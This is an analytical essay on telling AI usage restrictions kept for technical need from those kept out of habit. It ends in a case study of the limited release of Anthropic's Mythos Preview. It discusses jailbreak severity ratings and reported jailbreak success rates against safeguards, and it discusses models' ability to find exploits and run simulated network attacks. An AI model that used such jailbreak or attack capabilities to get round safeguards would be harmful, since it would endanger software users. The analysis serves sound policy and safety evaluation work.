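Raheemy and colleagues studied clutter in the construction industry. They held three focus groups of about seven hours each, with 29 safety experts in total. One researcher then spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites, following crews through whole shifts and asking what each safety task was for. The team sorted its findings into 11 types of clutter, in four families. The last column of the table gives hypothetical AI counterparts.

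| Family | Types | Example from construction | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Overcomplicated, overdone, repetitive | A work permit needs four signatures, though only one department has relevant oversight | Four teams approve every application for trusted access |
| Irrelevant | Misguided, misplaced, dead-end | A manager gets a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read | Monitoring flags more conversations than reviewers can read |
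| Inaccessible | Unreachable, noisy, buried | Lessons from past incidents are in quarterly PDFs that are hard to search | Researchers can apply for an exemption but can't find the form |
| Invalid | Incorrect, obsolete | New workers get training on tasks the job no longer involves | A filter guards against a flaw that newer models don't have |

Raheemy and colleagues call the first three families "conditional clutter", meaning that the activity could be useful if somebody fixed its design, timing or delivery. Invalid clutter is "pure clutter". It rests on a false assumption or no longer fits the work, so no redesign can make it useful.

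A restriction that has outlived its reason is pure clutter of the obsolete type. Nine of the 11 types of clutter are conditional, meaning that the precaution is useful but people carry it out badly. Finding an AI restriction slow, repetitive and annoying may therefore be a reason to repair it, but is not enough on its own to justify abolishing it.

Raheemy and colleagues also apply "clutter" to features of an activity rather than to the whole activity. The term therefore suits cases such as Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, only part of which was necessary.

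The study recorded which activities practitioners regarded as useless, but didn't measure whether those activities prevented injuries. This limit is important because workers can tell that nobody reads a report more easily than they can tell whether an activity has prevented an accident.

Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people from Australian construction firms, their clients, regulators, unions and other bodies. One contractor described a company that began tracking its vehicles live and was in constant contact with the drivers, yet still made them fill in a journey form. This case is probably the closest parallel to an AI restriction that stays in place after a better safeguard is introduced.

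Another interviewee described statements of safe working methods that had grown to between 60 and 90 pages. Because nobody read them, companies added a short card that covered the same risks, but kept the long documents. Outside inspection can also add paperwork. One contractor had four or five external auditors in a year, each with a different idea of what its safety system should contain.

Some safety work has a purpose other than preventing accidents. Rae and Provan (2019) argue in *Safety work versus the safety of work* that knowing what else people use safety activities for is important to understanding them. A restriction that stops no misuse may still satisfy an auditor or win a contract. The organisation then has a current reason to keep it, so it isn't just a habit, though critics may dislike the reason.

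### Unequal blame

Whoever lifts a restriction may be blamed for the next accident. If the restriction stays, many users each lose a little, and hardly anyone is blamed. Pierson finds a similar problem in politics, where the drawbacks of changing course come soon and the benefits come later, often to somebody else. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to tackle the long-term finances of the US state pension. Stockman refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem".

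The threshold rule for classifiers shows how much this imbalance can matter. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, so the right threshold is 1%. If the manager who sets the threshold feels the full harm of a miss but only a tenth of the harm of a wrong block, a miss is 990 times as bad for the manager, and the threshold falls to about 0.1%. An outsider who sees only the threshold can't tell whether the manager set it to prevent misuse or to avoid blame.

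The manager may not know either. A person who would suffer for a miss has much more reason to think hard about how bad a miss would be than about a student who didn't get an answer.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, and none of it measures how managers at AI companies weigh blame. Raheemy and colleagues report that earlier construction research found that clutter comes partly from defensive documentation and blame-shifting. In their own interviews, a field leader complained that after an accident people add new measures without asking why the existing procedures failed.

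Blame can also push organisations to loosen a restriction. A refusal that leaves a company defenceless during a cyberattack makes an embarrassing news story, and large customers can complain directly to the people who set the rules. Unequal blame should therefore have the most effect when the people who lose out are scattered or don't know what they are missing. A hospital with a large contract can more easily get a filter changed than a thousand biology students who are each refused once a month.

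### Copying between organisations

An organisation may also have a restriction because other organisations have it. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields*, a reprint of their 1983 article, describe three pressures that make organisations in the same field become alike. "Coercive" pressure comes from governments and others they depend on. "Mimetic" pressure leads them to imitate each other, especially when they are unsure what works. "Normative" pressure comes from the shared standards of a profession. Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism*, a podcast episode on the article, explains that DiMaggio and Powell rejected the idea that organisations become alike because they all pursue efficiency.

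Government pressure, imitation and shared professional training could all affect AI restrictions. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both limited new models to customers approved by the US government, and neither had to imitate the other to do so. A small developer that can't afford its own study of biological risk might copy a larger company's list of forbidden topics. Safety staff who trained together may carry the same ideas about responsible practice from one company to another.

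When companies copy each other's restrictions, a ban can seem better supported than it is. If ten companies ban the same use but nine of them copied the first, the ban rests on one company's judgement. Copying also protects managers from blame, because after an accident they can say they followed industry practice. A manager who departed from it would have to justify the decision alone.

Companies with similar models face similar threats, so they may adopt similar restrictions without copying each other. A restriction that doesn't suit a company's own model is better evidence of copying. Suppose a developer with a weak model blocks the same biology questions as the leading companies, although its model could tell users nothing they couldn't find with a search engine. The leading companies may have a good reason for the restriction, but that reason doesn't apply to this developer.

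### Reasons to keep an old or broad rule

Pierson warns against assuming that an institution exists because it does something useful. Assuming that a rule is useless because nobody remembers its purpose would be just as rash. Suppose a filter designed to block an old jailbreak hasn't caught an attempt for a year. The jailbreak may no longer work on newer models, or attackers may have stopped trying it because they know about the filter. The filter's record would be empty in both cases, so the company would have to test the jailbreak on the current model to find out which is true.

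Lim and colleagues note that nobody has tested what happens when organisations remove supposed clutter, and that doing so might remove something protective. The same lack of testing weakens any confident claim that an old AI restriction has no effect.

Another defence applies to rules that are too broad. Ellison and Holden (2013), in *A Theory of Rule Development*, model an organisation whose head knows the right decisions for every case but can't write them all down. The head can only tell an employee how to act in cases similar to one that has already come up. Each rule has four parts: a past case, an action, a measure of how similar a new case must be, and a priority for when rules conflict. If no rule applies, the employee picks one of two actions at random.

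Suppose an AI company finds a request it should have refused and tells its reviewers to refuse anything similar. The closest matches are mostly harmful, but the rule covers more and more harmless requests as the company widens it. If allowing a harmful request is as bad as refusing a harmless one, the company should keep widening the rule until the next requests it would add are half harmful and half harmless, because refusing those is no better than guessing. If allowing a harmful request is worse, the company should widen the rule further.

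The company knew that the finished rule would block many harmless requests. Ellison and Holden call this "excess breadth". In their model, it is the best choice available, and nobody in the organisation is lazy, frightened or protecting a job. A broad rule is therefore poor evidence of habit, at least when it is new.

The defence gets weaker with time. In the model, the organisation can add rules as new cases come up, so its decisions should improve. A company that has reviewed thousands of cases and still uses the rule it wrote in its first month cannot rely on this defence. The defence is also weaker for filters than for workplace rules, because a developer can train a classifier on a long, detailed policy that no employee would remember.

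Ellison and Holden also show that starting with a broad rule can be unwise if the organisation can never change its old rules, because the broad rule will cover cases that better rules could have handled later. It may then be better to start with a narrow rule, even if this leaves out cases the rule would have decided correctly. A company that starts with a broad rule and promises to narrow it later may find that set-up costs, contracts or fear of blame prevent it from doing so.

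Two similar organisations can also end up with a lasting difference in the quality of their rules because one happened to face more instructive cases early on. Two AI companies may therefore have different restrictions because they faced different incidents first, even if both reasoned well.

The safety-clutter research may also apply poorly to AI. Lim and colleagues cite similar complaints from healthcare, so clutter occurs outside construction, but restrictions in software are easier to test than rules on a building site. A developer can relax a filter for 1% of traffic, compare the results and restore it within minutes. It can also run a new classifier alongside the old one without letting the new one block anything. These tests should make unnecessary restrictions easier to find and remove.

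Construction companies can learn from frequent accidents. The industry employs 9% of Australian workers and accounted for 23% of the country's work-related deaths in 2023. Nobody has comparable figures for AI-assisted biological attacks, so a company that relaxes a biology filter and sees no disaster has learned very little. Restrictions kept out of habit may therefore be easier to correct when they target common, minor harms than when they target rare catastrophes.

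### Signs that each mechanism should leave

Outsiders can compare the dates and wording of published rules, but many of the other signs that a restriction persists out of habit are in budgets, minutes and job descriptions that companies keep private. Most signs also have an innocent explanation, so a single sign is weak evidence.

| Mechanism | Sign to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
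| Set-up costs | The company keeps adding limits to a vetting or filtering system it already has | Misuse has spread to new subjects |
| Learning | Staff measure how smoothly the restriction runs but never try the service without it | Even a small trial would be dangerous |
| Coordination | When asked to lift the rule, managers cite contracts and partners more than misuse | The partners have their own evidence of harm |
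| Adaptive expectations | Demand looks low, then jumps when the company lifts the limit for some users | The company advertised the change well |
| Safety clutter | New rules follow incidents, and nobody can name a rule that the company has removed | The threats have grown |
| Unequal blame | Lifting a limit needs senior approval but adding one doesn't, and nobody answers for wrong blocks | A miss really is much worse than a wrong block |
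| Copying | The rule repeats a rival's wording or numbers, including parts that don't fit | Both companies follow the same law or standard |
| Coarse rules | The rule is broad at first and gets narrower as the company reviews more cases | The company has given in to complaints |

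## Which evidence separates technical need from habit

Six tests can help an outsider tell technical need from habit, mainly using evidence that is often public, such as dates, published error rates and rivals' products. For each test, an investigator predicts what would probably happen if a technical constraint were keeping the restriction in place and what would happen if habit were, then checks which did happen.

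Political scientists use the term process tracing for this kind of detective work on a single case. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise comparing specific rival explanations instead of asking whether one explanation is true or false. Suppose a murder suspect's glove turns up at the crime scene. The glove is strong evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is the owner's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Likewise, a restriction that never changes may look like habit until the investigator learns of a government order that could explain it.

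Need and habit can also both be at work, so it helps to test each part of a restriction separately.

| Test | Expected if technical need explains the limit | Expected if habit explains it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people get the same capability elsewhere? | The limit covers what they can't get, and loosens as that changes | The limit stays after other tools catch up | Another model may match this one in general but not in the restricted skill |
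| Does the limit shrink when the safeguard improves? | Yes, by about as much as the error rates allow | It stays, or shrinks by much less | The company may release a more dangerous model at the same time |
| What came just before a change? | A tested improvement | Complaints, lost customers or bad publicity | A rival's release adds pressure but can also lower marginal risk |
| Do developers with similar models set similar limits? | Yes, and each limit fits the developer's own model | Limits follow each company's history, or copy a rival's | Some developers accept more risk than others |
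| Did the company write a lifting condition beforehand? | Yes, and it acts when it meets the condition | No, or it changes the condition after meeting it | In a new field, nobody may know what to measure |
| Who gets exceptions? | People who pose less risk or have more to protect | People who pay more, complain loudest or already had access | Big customers are often the best vetted too |

### Can people get the same capability elsewhere?

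A limit on what a model will answer prevents misuse only if the people it stops can't get equally good help from another source. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI models add beyond that of older technology such as search engines.

Anthropic built the same comparison into a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Graders add up four scores:

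- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of target or attack it works on
- how little effort and skill people need to turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find it.

If the jailbreak adds nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops and the rating is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have counted as serious. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even though the model had done the same thing, because "the baseline moved", as Anthropic puts it, and every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

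We can also apply the scale to restrictions by asking how severe a jailbreak would be if it completely defeated the restriction. If the answer is CJS-0, the restriction keeps nothing useful from attackers. A filter that stopped a model from finding Log4Shell would have had a good technical reason in early December 2021 but none now. Nobody could discover this change by watching the model, so somebody has to repeat the comparison with other tools. Graders may set a rating above the calculated score but not below it, so a rating can fall only when somebody recalculates the score.

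Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 are meant to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If the company applies that rule consistently, the limits should loosen as other models improve. Other developers may adopt similar comparisons. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own jailbreak rating system in November.

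Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are quickly catching up with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

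The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber ability, while Epoch AI had earlier found an average of four months for general ability. A company can therefore be right to keep a cyber restriction for a while after an open-weight model matches its own on general benchmarks.

With gaps this short, a restriction that exists only to keep a hacking ability from attackers loses much of its justification within a year. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over Mythos moot. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) stated that models with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's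 safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in calling a rival's model unsafe, but their finding also weakens the case for Anthropic's own cyber limits.

The comparison should use the restriction as it works in practice. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) warns against assuming that a closed model is safer than an open one without checking how well the closed model's safeguards work. If attackers can easily jailbreak a restricted model, the restriction may mostly stop honest users.

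Judging releases by marginal risk can also make dangerous decisions look harmless. If each of ten successive models raises the risk of an attack by 5% over the one before, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem and finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the one before.

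Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of 13 companies with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. They remark that a regulator would hardly let an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Some risks also grow with the number of users. A popular chatbot that gives bad health advice will hurt more people than an obscure one, so its developer may have good reason to keep a limit that a small rival lacks.

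This test can therefore show that one company's restriction no longer keeps an ability from attackers, but not that the ability is harmless.

### Does the limit shrink when the safeguard improves?

If a restriction exists because a safeguard makes too many mistakes, a better safeguard should allow a smaller restriction. We can estimate how much smaller by holding the number of missed attacks constant.

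The filter in the earlier worked example caught 95 of 100 harmful requests a day and wrongly blocked about 100,000 harmless ones. Suppose a new classifier catches the same 95 but flags only 0.25% of harmless traffic instead of 1%. The company could then block only about 25,000 harmless requests a day. If it still blocks 90,000, the old classifier's weakness no longer explains most of the restriction.

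The company might have used the improvement to catch more attacks rather than to reduce wrong blocks. That is a legitimate choice, and it would lower the published miss rate. If neither wrong blocks nor misses have fallen in the live product, the company hasn't used the improvement.

Under the threshold rule, a more capable model can justify more blocking because each miss may do more harm. Anthropic made the safety margin larger on Fable 5 than on earlier models, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the restriction only ever grows. A fair comparison uses the same model before and after the safeguard improved, or estimates how much more dangerous the new model is.

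The investigator also has to know which improvement the company was waiting for. Anthropic is blocking professional break-in testing on Fable 5 until it can better control who does it. A better text classifier therefore shouldn't change this limit much, but a reliable way to verify testers should. If one became available and Anthropic still blocked verified testers, its stated reason would no longer explain the limit.

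### What came just before the change?

Dates are often the easiest evidence to find. If a technical constraint explains a restriction, the technical improvement should come first, then the tests, then the relaxation. If the company instead loosens the rule after public criticism, before it could have built anything new, the rule was probably a choice.

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. When these safeguards flagged a request, the system sent it to a weaker model without telling the user. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. Two days is very little time to develop and test a new safeguard, so Anthropic evidently could do without hiding the switch,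 even if hiding it may have made the model harder to copy. The limit on distillation itself remained, so the quick change is evidence only about whether the secrecy was necessary.

Criticism can also give a company new information. If hospital staff complain that a filter blocks routine questions about drug doses, the company may measure the problem for the first time and find it worse than expected. If it then loosens the filter, the investigator can look for new measurements made between the complaint and the change to help tell whether the company was responding to evidence or giving in to pressure. The order of events also matters when limits are tightened. For example, Amazon reported a Fable 5 jailbreak before the government issued its order of 12 June.

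When a company loosens its limits after a rival's release, the reason is harder to identify. The company may fear losing customers, or the limits may no longer prevent much harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows for the second possibility. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own only if it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

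The limits a company chooses to loosen can help separate the two motives. Suppose a rival releases a model that is excellent at hacking but poor at biology. The company's own model now adds less risk in hacking, which might justify loosening its limits there, but not in virology. If the company loosens both, it is probably responding to competition, or to something unrelated to the rival.

The investigator can also check whether the company tested the rival's model first. Williams and colleagues explain that a quick judgement is unreliable because developers find it hard to measure even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Developers also keep some safeguards secret, so a company may wrongly conclude that a rival has weaker protections and use this to justify lowering its own.

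### Do similar developers set similar limits?

If present tools leave developers little choice, developers whose models are similarly capable in a restricted skill should end up with similar limits on it. AISI found in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had measured, so comparing their cyber limits is more informative than comparing either model's limits with those of a weaker model.

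Developers' safeguards differ widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that the amount an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably differed by more than a factor of a hundred across four leading models tested under identical conditions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in capability, but refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

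These differences show that a developer can release a capable model with weak limits, but not that doing so is safe. A careless rival's weaker limits are poor evidence that a careful company is acting out of habit. Even two careful companies may disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks describe many of the same methods but differ in their risk tiers, thresholds and how often they evaluate models.

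Similar limits across companies are weak evidence of technical need, because companies readily copy each other. Different limits at two companies with the same stated tolerance for risk are more informative.

### Did the company write down a lifting condition?

A lifting condition, which states in advance what would end a restriction, is useful evidence because the company commits to it before knowing the result. Suppose a company promises to lift a restriction once its classifier misses fewer than 1% of attacks on a named test. If the classifier reaches that figure and the company lifts the restriction, the company was probably sincere about its technical reason. Keeping the restriction after that point would cast doubt on the reason.

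Many real conditions for lifting restrictions are too vague for outsiders to check fully. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has publicly acknowledged lowering its safeguards in response to a rival, but they can't easily check whether it was right that overall risk wouldn't "meaningfully" increase. Anthropic's condition for allowing break-in testing specifies the kind of control required but not how good it has to be. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Even well-justified restrictions often have no clear lifting condition, so the lack of one is only weak evidence of habit.

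Companies can also change their conditions. Williams and colleagues report that in February 2025 Google DeepMind said its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. By September it had removed the statement. Investigators therefore need dated copies of company policies. A change is most suspicious when a company has just met the old condition and makes it stricter without citing a new danger.

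### Who gets the exceptions?

The threshold rule gives two good reasons to exempt somebody from a restriction: they are less likely to cause harm, or refusing them does more damage. OpenAI's framework includes the first reason under "trust-based access", where the safeguard is that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm.

Anthropic also considered what users had to protect when it gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. CX Today quotes Anthropic as saying that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Refusing to help such an organisation find its own vulnerabilities could do great harm.

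If anyone can avoid a restriction by buying an expensive subscription, with no check on who they are, risk doesn't explain the exception. This counts against technical need, though it is better evidence of commercial interest than of habit. Exceptions made out of habit would more typically go to users who already had access or who know whom to ask.

Large banks and cloud companies are rich, easy to vet and have a lot to defend, so we learn little from their access. A volunteer who maintains free software that millions of people use is a better test. If the volunteer gets access and a wealthy firm that fails vetting doesn't, the exceptions to the limits are based on risk and need. A small fee isn't suspicious in itself, since vetting costs money.

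### Combining the results

Some results deserve more weight than others. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) calls a test a "hoop" if an explanation must pass it to remain plausible, though passing doesn't prove the explanation right. A "smoking gun" strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence doesn't rule it out. A "straw in the wind" only slightly favours one explanation over another.

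Failing the marginal-risk test comes close to ruling out the claim that a restriction keeps a dangerous ability from attackers, but passing it does not confirm the claim. If a company set a condition for lifting a restriction, met it and then lifted the restriction, that is strong evidence of technical need, though the absence of such evidence does not rule out technical need. Most other results are weak evidence either way.

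Fairfield and Charman consider these categories unnecessary, because evidence varies in strength by degree. They use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a company stops unvetted users from using its model to find software flaws, and an investigator considers habit and technical need equally likely explanations. The odds start at 1 to 1. The investigator makes three observations. *All the probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.*

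| Observation | Probability if habit | Probability if need | Illustrative likelihood ratio, habit to need |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The company wrote no lifting condition | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| The classifier improved a year ago, but the limit hasn't changed | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Exceptions go to low-risk users, whatever they pay | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 1.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of habit, a probability of 75%. Someone who first thought need was four times as likely as habit would end at odds of 3 to 4, a 43% probability of habit. Fairfield and Charman suggest that researchers can report the likelihood ratios and let readers choose their own starting odds. They would call evidence decisive at a ratio of roughly 1,000 to 1, so a ratio of 3 is modest.

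The multiplication is correct only if each ratio takes account of the evidence already counted. The first two observations are connected. A company that set no condition for lifting a restriction has nothing to prompt a review, so it may take more than a year to loosen the restriction even if it sincerely based it on a technical problem. Suppose this raises the probability of an unchanged limit under technical need from 0.15 to 0.30, while the probability under habit stays at 0.60. The ratio for that observation then falls from 4 to 2, and the final odds fall to 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability of habit.

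An investigator can also easily count one fact twice. A newspaper report that the limit hasn't changed adds almost no evidence if the reporter read the same help page as the investigator. Multiplying the odds by 4 again would wrongly raise them from 3:1 to 12:1, or 92%. The same goes for rules that companies have copied from each other.

### Why company announcements are weak evidence

Companies like to present looser limits as technical progress. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "this source made this statement" rather than assuming the statement is true. A company that loosened a rule because its classifier improved would say so, but one that was losing customers might say the same. If the first company would say it 95% of the time and the second 80%, again using invented figures, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Before-and-after error rates are stronger evidence,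 because a company without a better classifier couldn't honestly produce them.

Announcements are also a biased sample of restrictions. A company has good reason to announce that better technology let it loosen a limit, but little reason to announce that another limit stayed in place for a year because nobody reviewed it. If an investigator collects 20 announced relaxations and finds a technical explanation for 18, that doesn't show that technical need explains 90% of restrictions. A better method is to list every restriction in an old usage policy and find out what happened to each one.

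Reports of failed safeguards are filtered in a similar way. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes non-disclosure agreements that suppress reports of vulnerabilities and AI companies with incentives to play down their severity. If the public hears about too few failures, safeguards will look better than they are, and a restriction that is still needed may look like habit.

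### Missing tools and missing disasters

A company chooses which safeguards to develop, so a technical constraint can result from habit. Suppose a company spends heavily on blocking hacking questions but nothing on verifying professional security testers. It can truthfully say every year that it has no reliable way to identify them. Checking whether the restriction shrinks when verification improves would not reveal the habit, because the company never works on verification.

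An investigator can check whether another developer already has the missing tool. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside its leaderboard, made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. A company that lacks one of these can't claim that nobody knows how to build it. If no developer has the tool, the investigator can look for research papers, job advertisements or trials that show somebody is trying to build it. Still, a company can't work on everything and may reasonably postpone a tool that would help only a few users.

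Rare disasters are a problem for all six tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that irreversible or global harms may leave no chance to learn from accidents. The absence of a disaster also teaches little. Suppose removing a biology filter would raise the annual chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The chance of five years without an attack would be 99.5% with the filter and 95% without it, so five such years would be almost no evidence about whether removing the filter had increased the risk tenfold.

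Developers can get better evidence by testing what a model can do with its filters off, or by studying models others have released without strong safeguards. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. This is evidence of what attackers could do, but it doesn't indicate how many will try.

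### Figures that companies keep secret

The evidence that would settle many cases is private, including miss rates, vetting costs and records of why managers kept a rule. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarise safety disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the scope of its redactions.

Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of the attacks that a filter misses would help attackers. Secrecy is therefore weak evidence of habit. But a company could safely publish when it last reviewed a restriction, what share of ordinary requests the restriction wrongly blocks, and how many applications for exceptions the company receives and approves. If it won't publish even these, protecting the public from misuse is a poor explanation for the secrecy, although the company may still be hiding them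 from competitors. An independent auditor could examine the more sensitive figures and report whether they support the company's stated reason.

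## Was Claude Mythos Preview withheld for safety, for lack of computing power or for publicity?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model so far, and gave it only to selected organisations. The company said the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws made a general release too dangerous. Nine weeks later, it began selling a model of the same class to the public. That left little time for a habit to form, so the serious alternatives to Anthropic's explanation are a shortage of computing power and a wish for publicity.

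### What Anthropic announced

In a draft blog post that leaked before the announcement, Anthropic described two obstacles to a general release of Mythos, danger and cost. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left the draft in a publicly searchable data store. In it, Anthropic warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks and planned to give defenders early access. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes another passage, in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

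Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives danger as the only reason for the limits. Under the programme, also called Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. It began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

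Anthropic said it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but hoped to offer similar models once it had safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It would try the safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected rivals to release comparable models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

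Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when its models need stronger protection. According to hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of the model's safety report, this policy did not require Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic made a new judgement, without a threshold set in advance that outsiders could check.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

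### The case that the model was dangerous

A cyberattack usually needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, and an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of that flaw. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities and building exploits.

Its examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The software's maintainers had fixed these flaws, so Anthropic could publish the details. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint. Outsiders could not check these claims until Anthropic released the details, which they could then compare with the hash to confirm what it knew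 in April.

The UK's AISI tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

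The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to this result, completing the attack in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The security expert Bruce Schneier noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the OpenAI model was generally available. If the two models were equally dangerous, Anthropic was withholding capabilities that people could already get elsewhere.

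However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few for that difference to mean much. The newer version also finished an attack on a second simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished that attack before.

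Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building. It estimates that the version of Mythos Anthropic gave its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. One benchmark tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of exploit on 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

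In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also call this ability one of the primary reasons for the limited release. They wrote this in late May, after six weeks of public argument, so it is weaker evidence of the original motive than a document from April would be.

The evidence on how well Mythos Preview finds security flaws is mixed. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the 423 security flaws it fixed in Firefox in April. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used data transfer tool that several AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability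 and raised four false alarms.

### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

The security company AISLE tested Anthropic's best-known examples on smaller, cheaper models. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company gave eight models the faulty section of code from FreeBSD, another operating system, explained what the code did, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of eight models worked out the whole problem, even though the prompt hinted at where to look.

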